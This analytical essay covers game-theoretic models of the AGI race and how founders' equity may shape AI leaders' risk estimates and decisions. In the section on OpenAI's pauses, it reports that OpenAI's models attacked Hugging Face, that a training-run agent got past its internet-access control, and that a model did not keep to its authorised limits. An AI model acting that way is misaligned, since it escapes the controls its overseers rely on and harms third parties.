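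Tan's model also compares leading and following at a single moment. He assumes that AGI becomes safer as research on it continues, quickly at first and then more slowly, according to the formula

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, τ (tau) is the time spent on research and λ (lambda) is how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.8 a year, AGI is about 80% safe after two years and 91% safe after three. By waiting one more year, both players would more than halve their danger. But a player who is sure that the rival will deploy today can't use that year, and Tan leaves the best time to deploy for future work.

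### Believing oneself the safer builder

Two companies may not think they are equally safe. Suppose a founder believes that her own system would be safe with probability π₁ and her rival's with the lower probability π₂. The catastrophe no longer cancels out, but the remaining difference favours racing. If the winner takes everything, going first is better for her than following by

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

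Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With the same figures as before, a founder who thinks her system is 80% safe and her rival's is 79% safe has a premium of 1. This covers the whole cost of deploying, so she would go first even for no prize. If she thinks her rival's system is only 75% safe, the premium is 5, and she would pay to go first.

The premium grows with D, so the founder who fears the catastrophe most has the strongest reason to race. If two founders each believe they are five percentage points safer than the other, both will race, although at least one is wrong. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, though he paraphrases them.

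A founder with a large saviour premium would race even without equity. But owning shares could affect whether she thinks her company is safer in the first place, since people tend to judge their own side too generously. That belief lets her pursue a fortune while feeling that she is protecting everyone. She may also be right, since some companies are presumably more careful than others.

### How certain the rival must be

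The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan's follower can do nothing to prevent it. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive. There, the threshold for attacking first is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons. This threshold rises as nuclear war becomes more destructive.

AI companies may be somewhere between these two cases. The following extension is not in Tan's paper. Suppose that if the founder holds back, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. The two systems are equally safe and the winner takes everything. Holding back now costs her q(1 − π)D on average, so she prefers to go first if the prize is above

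(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

This is Tan's race threshold when q is 1 and the break-even threshold when q is 0. The table gives the results when I is 1 and π is 0.8.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Race threshold if D is 100 | Race threshold if D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| 0% | 26.25 | 251.25 |

A 10% chance that the rival will hold back triples the race threshold when D is 100, from 1.25 to 3.75. When D is 1,000, it raises the threshold to 26.25. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters unless the rival is certain to deploy. Tan's result is correct for the case he describes, but it doesn't show that shared ruin never deters anyone.

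Even so, competition weakens the deterrent a good deal. With D at 100, a founder with a prize of 10 would hold back if she had no rival, but would go ahead if she thought the chance that a rival would deploy was above 65%. That belief is plausible when there are several rivals. If four rivals each have an even chance of deploying and decide independently, the chance that at least one will deploy is 94%.

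The founder can't observe this probability, so her wishes could affect her estimate of it too. If she estimates 60%, she holds back from a prize of 10, and if she estimates 70%, she goes ahead. No test could tell her which figure is right. A founder who wants to launch may listen more closely to rumours that a rival is nearly ready. Equity could therefore push her towards launching both by raising the prize and by making her readier to believe that she has no choice.

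Her estimate can also be self-fulfilling. If she races because she expects her rival to, the rival has more reason to expect her to race. But companies sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face.

The extension also changes the saviour's calculation. If we ignore the prize and the cost of deploying, going first lowers the overall danger when the founder's own risk is smaller than q times the rival's. The imagined Anthropic employee in Samin's thread, who put Anthropic's risk at 15% and the rival's at 30%, should therefore prefer to build only if the rival is more than 50% likely to build.

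Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious AI disaster that most people survive, would slow the race, because even if it convinced everyone that D is larger than they had thought, D cancels out. Tan accepts that a disaster could help if it led governments to change the rewards for going first. Under the extended formula, however, a warning shot could work in two ways. It could raise a founder's estimate of D, and an increase from 100 to 1,000 when q was 90% would raise her threshold sevenfold. It could also lower q by frightening her rivals or their governments.

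### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, models the choice two countries face before a race to build AGI begins. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. The first to build it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

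Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. The table gives what one country can expect at two levels of danger.

| Cost of the danger | This country's choice | If the rival keeps a normal pace | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal pace | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Normal pace | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the danger costs 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 at a normal pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. When the danger costs 30, a country does better by matching its rival. If both are going at a normal pace, neither gains by accelerating, so restraint is stable. Abraham and colleagues find that this happens whenever c is greater than

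(0.5 − x)(A − B)

which is the expected gain from accelerating alone, before counting the danger. In the example it is 20.

This seems to contradict Tan, but his cancellation also appears in the last column of the table. Once the rival accelerates, a country gains 20 by doing the same, whether the danger lowers its payoff by 10 or 30. Tan says the results differ because his model starts with the race already under way and the rival accelerating by default. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a company or country that stopped could expect its rivals to stop too.

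A developer need not be sure that its rival will also keep a normal pace. When the loss from the danger is 30, these payoffs favour a normal pace as long as the chance that the rival will accelerate is below one in three. If the loss were 2,000, a normal pace would be better even if the rival were 98% likely to accelerate. As in the extension of Tan's model, a worse catastrophe makes restraint worthwhile even for a developer that trusts its rival less.

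Equity makes restraint less stable by widening the gap between the value of winning (A) and the value of losing (B). Suppose two founders face the payoffs in the table, with a loss of 30 from the danger. If extra shares raised the value of winning from 100 to 180 and left the value of losing at 20, the gain from accelerating alone would double from 20 to 40. Because that gain exceeds the loss of 30, each founder would accelerate even if she trusted the other to hold back.

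*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar model to answer Ash, who thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. That would be correct if doom were only as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, restraint is stable once the chance of doom is above 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. For a selfish founder, this rule is equivalent to the original break-even formula. For an average person offered a tenfold rise in consumption, the logarithmic curve makes doom about 2.6 times as bad as winning is good, which gives the same 28% threshold as before.

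Whether selfish executives could agree to stop depends on the same uncertain facts about money as whether one would stop alone. For billionaires on the steeper curve, almost any risk of extinction would make an agreement to stop stable. On the logarithmic curve, the executives might need to believe the risk was at least 10%, depending on how much they stood to gain.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly whether to accelerate, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Restraint is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that the normal pace is worth more in the meantime. If the danger counts as a loss of 10 units and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a round, restraint becomes stable when a round at the normal pace is worth at least 1.1 units more than a round of accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference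 has to be at least 10 units. An agreement between AI companies might therefore be hardest to keep when they are closest to a dangerous system. It would be harder still because a company that accelerates usually earns more in the meantime.

All of these models have two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a certain size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, much as in Tan's suicide region.

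Information about the competitors could make a race safer or more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how skilled they and their rivals are, while Abraham and colleagues think countries need ways to check on each other before they can cooperate. Both can be right, because learning that a rival is close behind gives a competitor reason to hurry, but learning that the rival is keeping a promise to go slowly gives it reason to do the same. An inspector who checked the promise, however, would probably also find out how close the rival was. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while AGI is far off and to set off a sprint at the end, when a player sees that its rival is almost ready.

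### An experiment on racing

The models assume that people respond sensibly to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

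A winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also measured each person's taste for risk by offering a choice of six coin-toss gambles, but that choice did not predict how often the person chose unsafe development.

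The rival's last move predicted whether players chose unsafe development better than their attitude to risk did. In one of the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. This fits the idea that competition matters more than a general willingness to gamble, but the researchers had not planned this analysis. In the analysis they had planned, the effect was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence for the paper's title claim, that falling behind makes people less safe, is also weak, because the result was significant in only some versions of the analysis.

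Frequent unsafe play was not necessarily reckless. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, one unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always plays safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe move out of nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The setback also differed from extinction, because a player who lost the race could not suffer it and one player's unsafe choices never endangered the other. The game therefore lacked the term that cancels out in Tan's model. Participants who copied an unsafe rival were protecting their chance of the prize, and they can't have been thinking that they would be ruined anyway. People who would share the ruin a rival caused might be more tempted to race, for Tan's reason, or might try harder to persuade the rival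 to stop.

### Sharing the prize

If rivalry makes the prize decisive, one remedy is to make winning less valuable compared with losing. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made beforehand that the winner will share the profits of AGI. If the follower receives a share S, the race threshold rises from I/π to

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

With the same figures as before, a 25% share for the follower raises the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5, and a 40% share raises it to 6.25. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first and the race stops. To close the suicide region completely, the follower needs a share of

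(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is 20/41, or about 49%. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the share has to be to one half.

This is discouraging, because few founders would agree to give a rival half of everything. But Tan's formula again assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. A founder with a prize of 10 would let such a rival go first only if she expected at least a 44% share as the follower. If she thought the rival only 90% likely to deploy, a 33% share would be enough.

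Prize-sharing directly reduces the influence of equity. Two founders who swapped half their shares would each own the same amount of both companies, and neither would lose money if the other launched first. Pledging the money to charity, as Anthropic's founders did, doesn't have the same effect, because a founder who wants to choose which causes it funds still has a reason to win.

A windfall clause can share only money, though. A founder who came second would still miss out on the fame of building AGI first, and a country would still fear its rival's power. The clause also depends on the winner keeping its promise. In Tan's model the winner dominates everyone else, so it is hard to see who could make it pay.

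### Paying before the disaster

Tan's other remedy is to make the leader pay a penalty that the follower doesn't. Because only one side of the comparison contains the penalty, it doesn't cancel out. If the leader has to pay a sum P whenever its AGI causes a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything, the race threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

A penalty of 100 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 26.25. Tan calculates that the penalty should be twice D, or 200, because the catastrophe harms both players and the leader should count both losses. That raises the threshold to 51.25, the smallest prize that would justify deploying AGI if we added the two players' gains and losses together. On the same principle, a real penalty for extinction would have to cover the losses of 8 billion people, which is far more than any company owns.

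A larger problem is that nobody would be alive to collect it. Weil's proposal avoids this by charging companies after smaller accidents. Tan would charge them even earlier, by requiring a company to place a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. The company would lose the deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate from an outside body, whether or not anything went wrong.

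Tan's formula doesn't quite describe this arrangement, because it includes the penalty only when there is a catastrophe. If the company is certain to lose its deposit if it launches without a certificate, the race threshold is (I + P)/π. The deposit would then have to be only 40, instead of 200, to raise the threshold to 51.25. Any deposit above 7 would stop a founder whose prize is 10, although she would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The deposit only has to outweigh what she would gain by racing, which is much smaller than the harm she might do.

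Liability for survivable disasters can also discourage a company from risking extinction if the same faults could cause both. Tan argues that a company about to deploy AGI can't tell whether people would survive a failure. Suppose the chance of failure is 20%, made up of a 15% chance of a survivable disaster and a 5% chance of extinction. A penalty of 100 that courts could collect only if people survived would still cost the company 15 on average and raise its race threshold to 20. Like Weil's proposal, this deterrent would fail if the company learned to prevent only the survivable disasters.

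So a penalty can deter a company from risking a ruin that nobody would survive to punish, as long as the penalty is for taking the risk and not for the result. This makes the certificate essential. To issue it, an outside body would have to judge whether a system more capable than people is safe, using tests that models may recognise as tests, and companies with a great deal of money at stake would press that body to approve their systems. The deposit would also have to apply to every serious competitor. If only one country required it, companies there would have a strong reason not to launch without a certificate, but a rival abroad would still race for any prize above 1.25.

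## What AI leaders with and without large stakes have said and done

A large stake could make a founder underestimate the danger of AI, accept more of it, or hurry to beat a rival. We can compare AI leaders' public estimates, explanations and decisions with those of people who own little or nothing in the industry.

### Estimates of the danger

If owning shares lowers people's estimates of the danger, founders should give lower figures than researchers with no company to protect. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, and published the results in September 2026. Most were academics with no company affiliation, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss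 of human power.

Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). His public estimate is roughly in line with the researchers' answers, although he owns a large stake in Anthropic and most of them own nothing comparable. Alexander and Hindustan Times give the views of several others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for research behind today's AI systems.

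| Person or group | Stated chance of disaster | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the survey | At least 10%, according to more than half | Mostly academics |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% within ten years | Scientist at Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 50% | Left Google in 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | About 50%, soon after AI reaches human level | Left OpenAI in 2021 |
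| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | Left OpenAI in 2024 |
| Yann LeCun | Not worried | Runs a $3 billion AI company |

The highest figure comes from someone who left OpenAI, and the only person who isn't worried runs a company, as we would expect if money lowered people's estimates. But these are a few well-known people, and LeCun was just as dismissive before he started his company. The figures are also hard to compare, because the survey includes disasters that leave people alive but disempowered, Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, and Christiano's assumes that AI has already reached human level.

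If Amodei means the figure he gives, he hasn't persuaded himself that the danger is tiny, so that kind of bias doesn't explain why he is going ahead. Most of his range is above the highest risk of death that a selfish founder with $20 billion would accept to keep her company going. By the earlier calculation, that limit is about 14% on the logarithmic curve and almost zero with γ at 2.

He may think instead that stopping would do little to reduce the danger. In a November essay, he argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI's benefits are great. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Wealth could still bias his belief that rivals would carry on without Anthropic, or that Anthropic is the safer builder, and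 neither belief can be checked against an estimate of the total danger from AI.

### People who never became founders

Even a clear difference in how founders and other people treat AI risk would not prove bias. It could instead reflect who becomes a founder (a selection effect), since people who thought the risk unacceptable presumably didn't start AI companies.

Suppose 1,000 people could each start an AI company. Half put the risk of extinction at 5% and half at 40%. If 50 people from the less worried half start companies, but only 10 from the more worried half do, the founders' average estimate will be about 11% and everyone else's about 23%. The founders would look biased by money even though it had not changed anyone's estimate.

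Resignations have the same effect on a company's staff. Suppose 80 of its 100 employees put the risk at 5% and the other 20 put it at 50%, for an average of 14%. If 10 of those 20 resign, the average falls to 10%.

Selection can also raise founders' average estimate of the risk. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has more reason than most both to start an AI company and to fear the result. If Anthropic's founders began with an average estimate of 40% and wealth reduced it to 20%, they would still sound at least as worried as many researchers. So the comparison with the survey can't rule out bias either.

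It would help to know what founders believed before they had anything to gain. Alexander points to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not then work in the technology industry, debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an OpenAI employee, Amodei worried that competing companies would neglect safety in an arms race and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

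This is good evidence that money did not create Amodei's fear. But we can't tell whether money has since reduced it, because we have no probability estimate from those years to compare with his present one.

### The charge that shareholders exaggerate

Other critics think equity leads executives to exaggerate the danger. Alexander describes three versions of this charge. Executives may make frightening claims to advertise the product, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to help a business, or to distract people from smaller harms, such as plagiarism. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep competitors out.

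David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, criticized Amodei's proposals for compulsory audits and waiting periods. He said that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). For example, a $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but it could bankrupt a start-up.

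Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies whose models are the most powerful or close to it. But he doesn't say where the cutoff should be, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The charge is much stronger if the rules would cover start-ups than if they would cover only Anthropic's largest rivals.

Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence against the claim that executives invented the danger, but weaker against the claim that a company can use a sincere fear to its own advantage. UA.News also reports a different defence from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching this debate and distrusts the industry. However, the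 same article says that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that one of its main lobbyists then promised changes, so some of the lobbying was evidently private.

thezvi reports that Anthropic's IPO filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic's warnings were mainly advertising, we might expect it to make the most of them when selling shares. The State of AI notes that talking about extinction had done Anthropic little harm and had even helped its reputation, but that a company is legally liable for the risks it describes to investors.

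That fits the more familiar worry, that people with something to sell understate its dangers. It is not strong evidence, because lawyers write such filings to protect a company from lawsuits, and they had reasons both to include the risk and to keep it short. An executive can also exaggerate one danger while understating another. He may gain both from warning that AI in general could kill everyone and from believing that his own next model is safe.

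Financial interests match opinions on both sides of the debate over slowing AI development. The journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown would suit AI companies because each new model costs more than the last, and slowing down would make it easier for investors to see how the companies will make a profit. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips. Both examples come from UA.News. Money may have shaped these opinions, but people may also choose work that suits the opinions they already have.

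### The reasons leaders give

Some leaders have given reasons that have little to do with money. When Elon Musk launched his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said he had more or less accepted that AI might turn out badly, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Musk is extremely rich, but someone with no shares could be just as curious. His remark is hard to reconcile with the shared-downside argument, which assumes that people fear a disaster too much to be curious about it.

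In 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He seems to have been at least half joking. Taken literally, the remark describes someone who enjoys the gains before the ruin, though Altman later took no direct equity in OpenAI.

Greg Brockman's reported remarks are more relevant to how a company makes decisions. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, suggested that AI developers could form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is Hedley's memory of an argument he lost. OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2017 and had no shares for Brockman to own, so his wish to win seems to have come before his fortune.

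Quartz reports that Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". This suggests he doesn't think the prospect of dying is enough to make people ignore the money. The remark doesn't show how much he thinks the money influences him.

### A pledge dropped and a call to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

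Money could explain the change, but rivalry could explain it equally well. Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO that June, and investors might have disliked a promise to stop work.

If Anthropic cared mainly about money, it would use a lead to sell more, whereas it could wait if it cared mainly about what rivals would do. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. This supports the rivalry explanation, although Amodei is describing his own company's sacrifice and outsiders can't easily check how large the lead was.

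On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he thought that even an extra year or two for safety research before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four largest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were among those who agreed.

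Anthropic offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals did. But most of the limits Amodei proposed depended on the whole industry accepting them, as Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. A conditional promise like that requires nothing of the person making it as long as somebody refuses. A sincere person who thought stopping alone was useless would make the same promise, so we can't tell from its wording whether the person making it is sincere.

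Efforts to persuade the others would be better evidence. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make the limits compulsory, but by early December there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan. A law would bind Anthropic as well, so asking for one is more convincing than offering to slow down if everyone else does. The request would be more convincing still if the law seemed likely to pass.

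### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed IPO

OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after its models attacked Hugging Face. In September an agent in a training run got past a control on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and halted several other uses of them, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

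Shelving a finished model gives up revenue, so these decisions are evidence that AI companies don't always put money first. They don't show that fear of extinction was the reason, because a model that broke into another company could bring lawsuits and scandal, and someone who cared only about OpenAI's value might have shelved it too. Personal wealth also can't easily explain the difference between this caution and OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025, because Altman had no direct equity on either occasion and Brockman had a large stake on both.

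OpenAI's decision to postpone its IPO has had more than one explanation. In June the company was considering a delay until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). In September it said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

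By December, OpenAI's IPO was expected in the first half of 2027. The company was also trying to raise money privately. After investors showed less interest than it had hoped, it had cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it wanted from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

OpenAI was considering whether to delay going public before the attack on Hugging Face, so safety can't be the whole explanation. It may have become an additional reason, or a more respectable one. If OpenAI had been offered the price it wanted and still refused to go public, we would know much more about its motives.

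### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei promised that day that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would not bend to business or political pressure, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

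Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

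Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is some of the best evidence that a company with very rich founders will accept a delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before it sold them any shares.

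Tech Trenches is much less impressed, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products that earned money, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

The delay may not have cost the founders anything, either. On the day of Amodei's announcement, the share price rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, according to WPXI. Each founder held about 240 million shares and so gained about $3.5 billion. But the index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its indexes at the end of the same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. We therefore can't tell how investors reacted to the delay. If they liked it, a founder who cared only about money would have delayed too.

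A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. But a company that made no progress for six weeks would still improve its models nearly 1.8 times as much that year as it would have in a full year at the old speed.

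### Employees who left money behind

Some employees have given up money, or risked it, because they thought their company was too dangerous. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Altman later said OpenAI would not take back shares that former employees had earned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and probably gave up millions of dollars. Alexander describes both cases and says there are dozens more.

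Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. So his complaint was more about competition than about his colleagues' greed.

These resignations show that equity doesn't control everybody, but they don't support the shared-downside argument. A researcher who leaves a company of thousands hardly changes his own chance of dying. If Kokotajlo had cared only about himself and believed there was an 80% chance of disaster, he would have had good reason to sign, keep the money and enjoy it while he could. He must have had some motive other than fear for his own life, such as concern for other people or a wish to speak freely.

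We also can't judge how strongly money motivates the others to stay. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so dozens of departures across the industry are a small share of the people who could have left. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones.

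Some of those who stay may be waiting for their shares to pay out, while others may think they can do more good inside. Umoh describes this choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving an institution) and "voice" (staying to change it). She adds that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principle from an attempt to clear their names. Drake Thomas still worked at Anthropic when he said he would give up his equity for better odds of survival, and either reason for staying would fit his case.

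### Giving the money away

The Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the IPO price. They can revoke the pledge and have not settled when or to whom they will give, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), so it may not remove most of their interest in how the company does. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

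Even a binding pledge of this kind might not make a selfish founder more careful. Suppose the founder who would have $20 billion after going ahead and $2 billion after stopping had to give away 80% in either case, leaving her $4 billion or $400 million. Going ahead would still make her ten times as rich, and the extra money would matter slightly more to her because she had less. Her break-even risk would therefore rise from about 14% to 16% on the logarithmic curve, and from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 3,100 with γ at 2.

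A limit on what she could keep would work better. If she had to give away everything above $4 billion, she would have $4 billion after going ahead and $2 billion after stopping. Her break-even risk would fall to about 5% on the logarithmic curve and 1 in 28,000 with γ at 2. If she could keep no more than $2 billion, she would have no financial reason to go ahead.

| What the founder gives away | After stopping | After going ahead | Break-even risk, logarithmic | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
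|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 billion | $20 billion | 14% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 80% of everything | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | 16% | 1 in 3,100 |
| Everything above $4 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | 5% | 1 in 28,000 |
| Everything above $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0 | 0 |

These figures leave out a founder's wish to have more to give away. Anthropic's charitable fund could strengthen that wish. Canelakes reports that the company gave the fund 5% of its shares, and that its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a fixed level. A faster rise in the share price would therefore bring more money to good causes as well as to founders.

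Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all their shares and still help run the company. They jointly control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Each can help decide how to use those votes as long as he or she keeps 2% of the ordinary shares held at the IPO, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. The pledge to donate shares would therefore do little to restrain a founder who mainly wanted influence.

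Anthropic would also need money from customers even if its chief executive owned no shares, because its commitments exceed its cash. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

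Altman comes closest to being such a chief executive. On 30 November he and Brockman published a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people until companies can prove their safeguards. Their stakes in OpenAI are very different, which suggests that equity doesn't determine what a leader will say in public. But they are only two people, and they run the same company. Altman's influence and reputation also depend on its success, even if his fortune does not.

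### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful evidence about beliefs would be private estimates of the risk that the same people gave before and after they became rich. Founders may be too few and too unusual for a good comparison, but AI companies have thousands of employees. Some joined just before a large rise in the share price and others just after, so people with similar jobs and opinions can differ greatly in wealth.

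Suppose two groups of engineers put the risk at 15% when they were hired. A year later, the group with $5 million each puts it at 9%, and the group with $500,000 each puts it at 12%. News about the technology could explain a three-point fall in both groups. The further three-point fall in the richer group would be evidence that money had affected their beliefs, if the groups were otherwise alike. Researchers would also have to follow the people who resigned, because the same gap could appear if worried engineers were more likely to leave the richer group.

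Limits on selling shares offer another test. Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. If money keeps worried employees quiet, more of them should resign or speak out soon after they can sell. If they stay because they think they can make the company safer, the date should make little difference. The test would be harder to interpret if a frightening new model appeared at about the same time.

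To find out whether wealth affects decisions, researchers would need records of the delays that safety staff asked for, what each was likely to cost, and who supported it. The records would also have to include cancelled launches, which outsiders seldom hear about. Anthropic's board might allow a comparison between founders and directors with few or no shares, because an independent trust elects four of its seven directors. If the directors with few or no shares regularly voted for delays that the founders opposed, and both groups gave similar estimates of the danger and of what rivals would do, it would be much more likely than it now seems that wealth influenced the founders' decisions.
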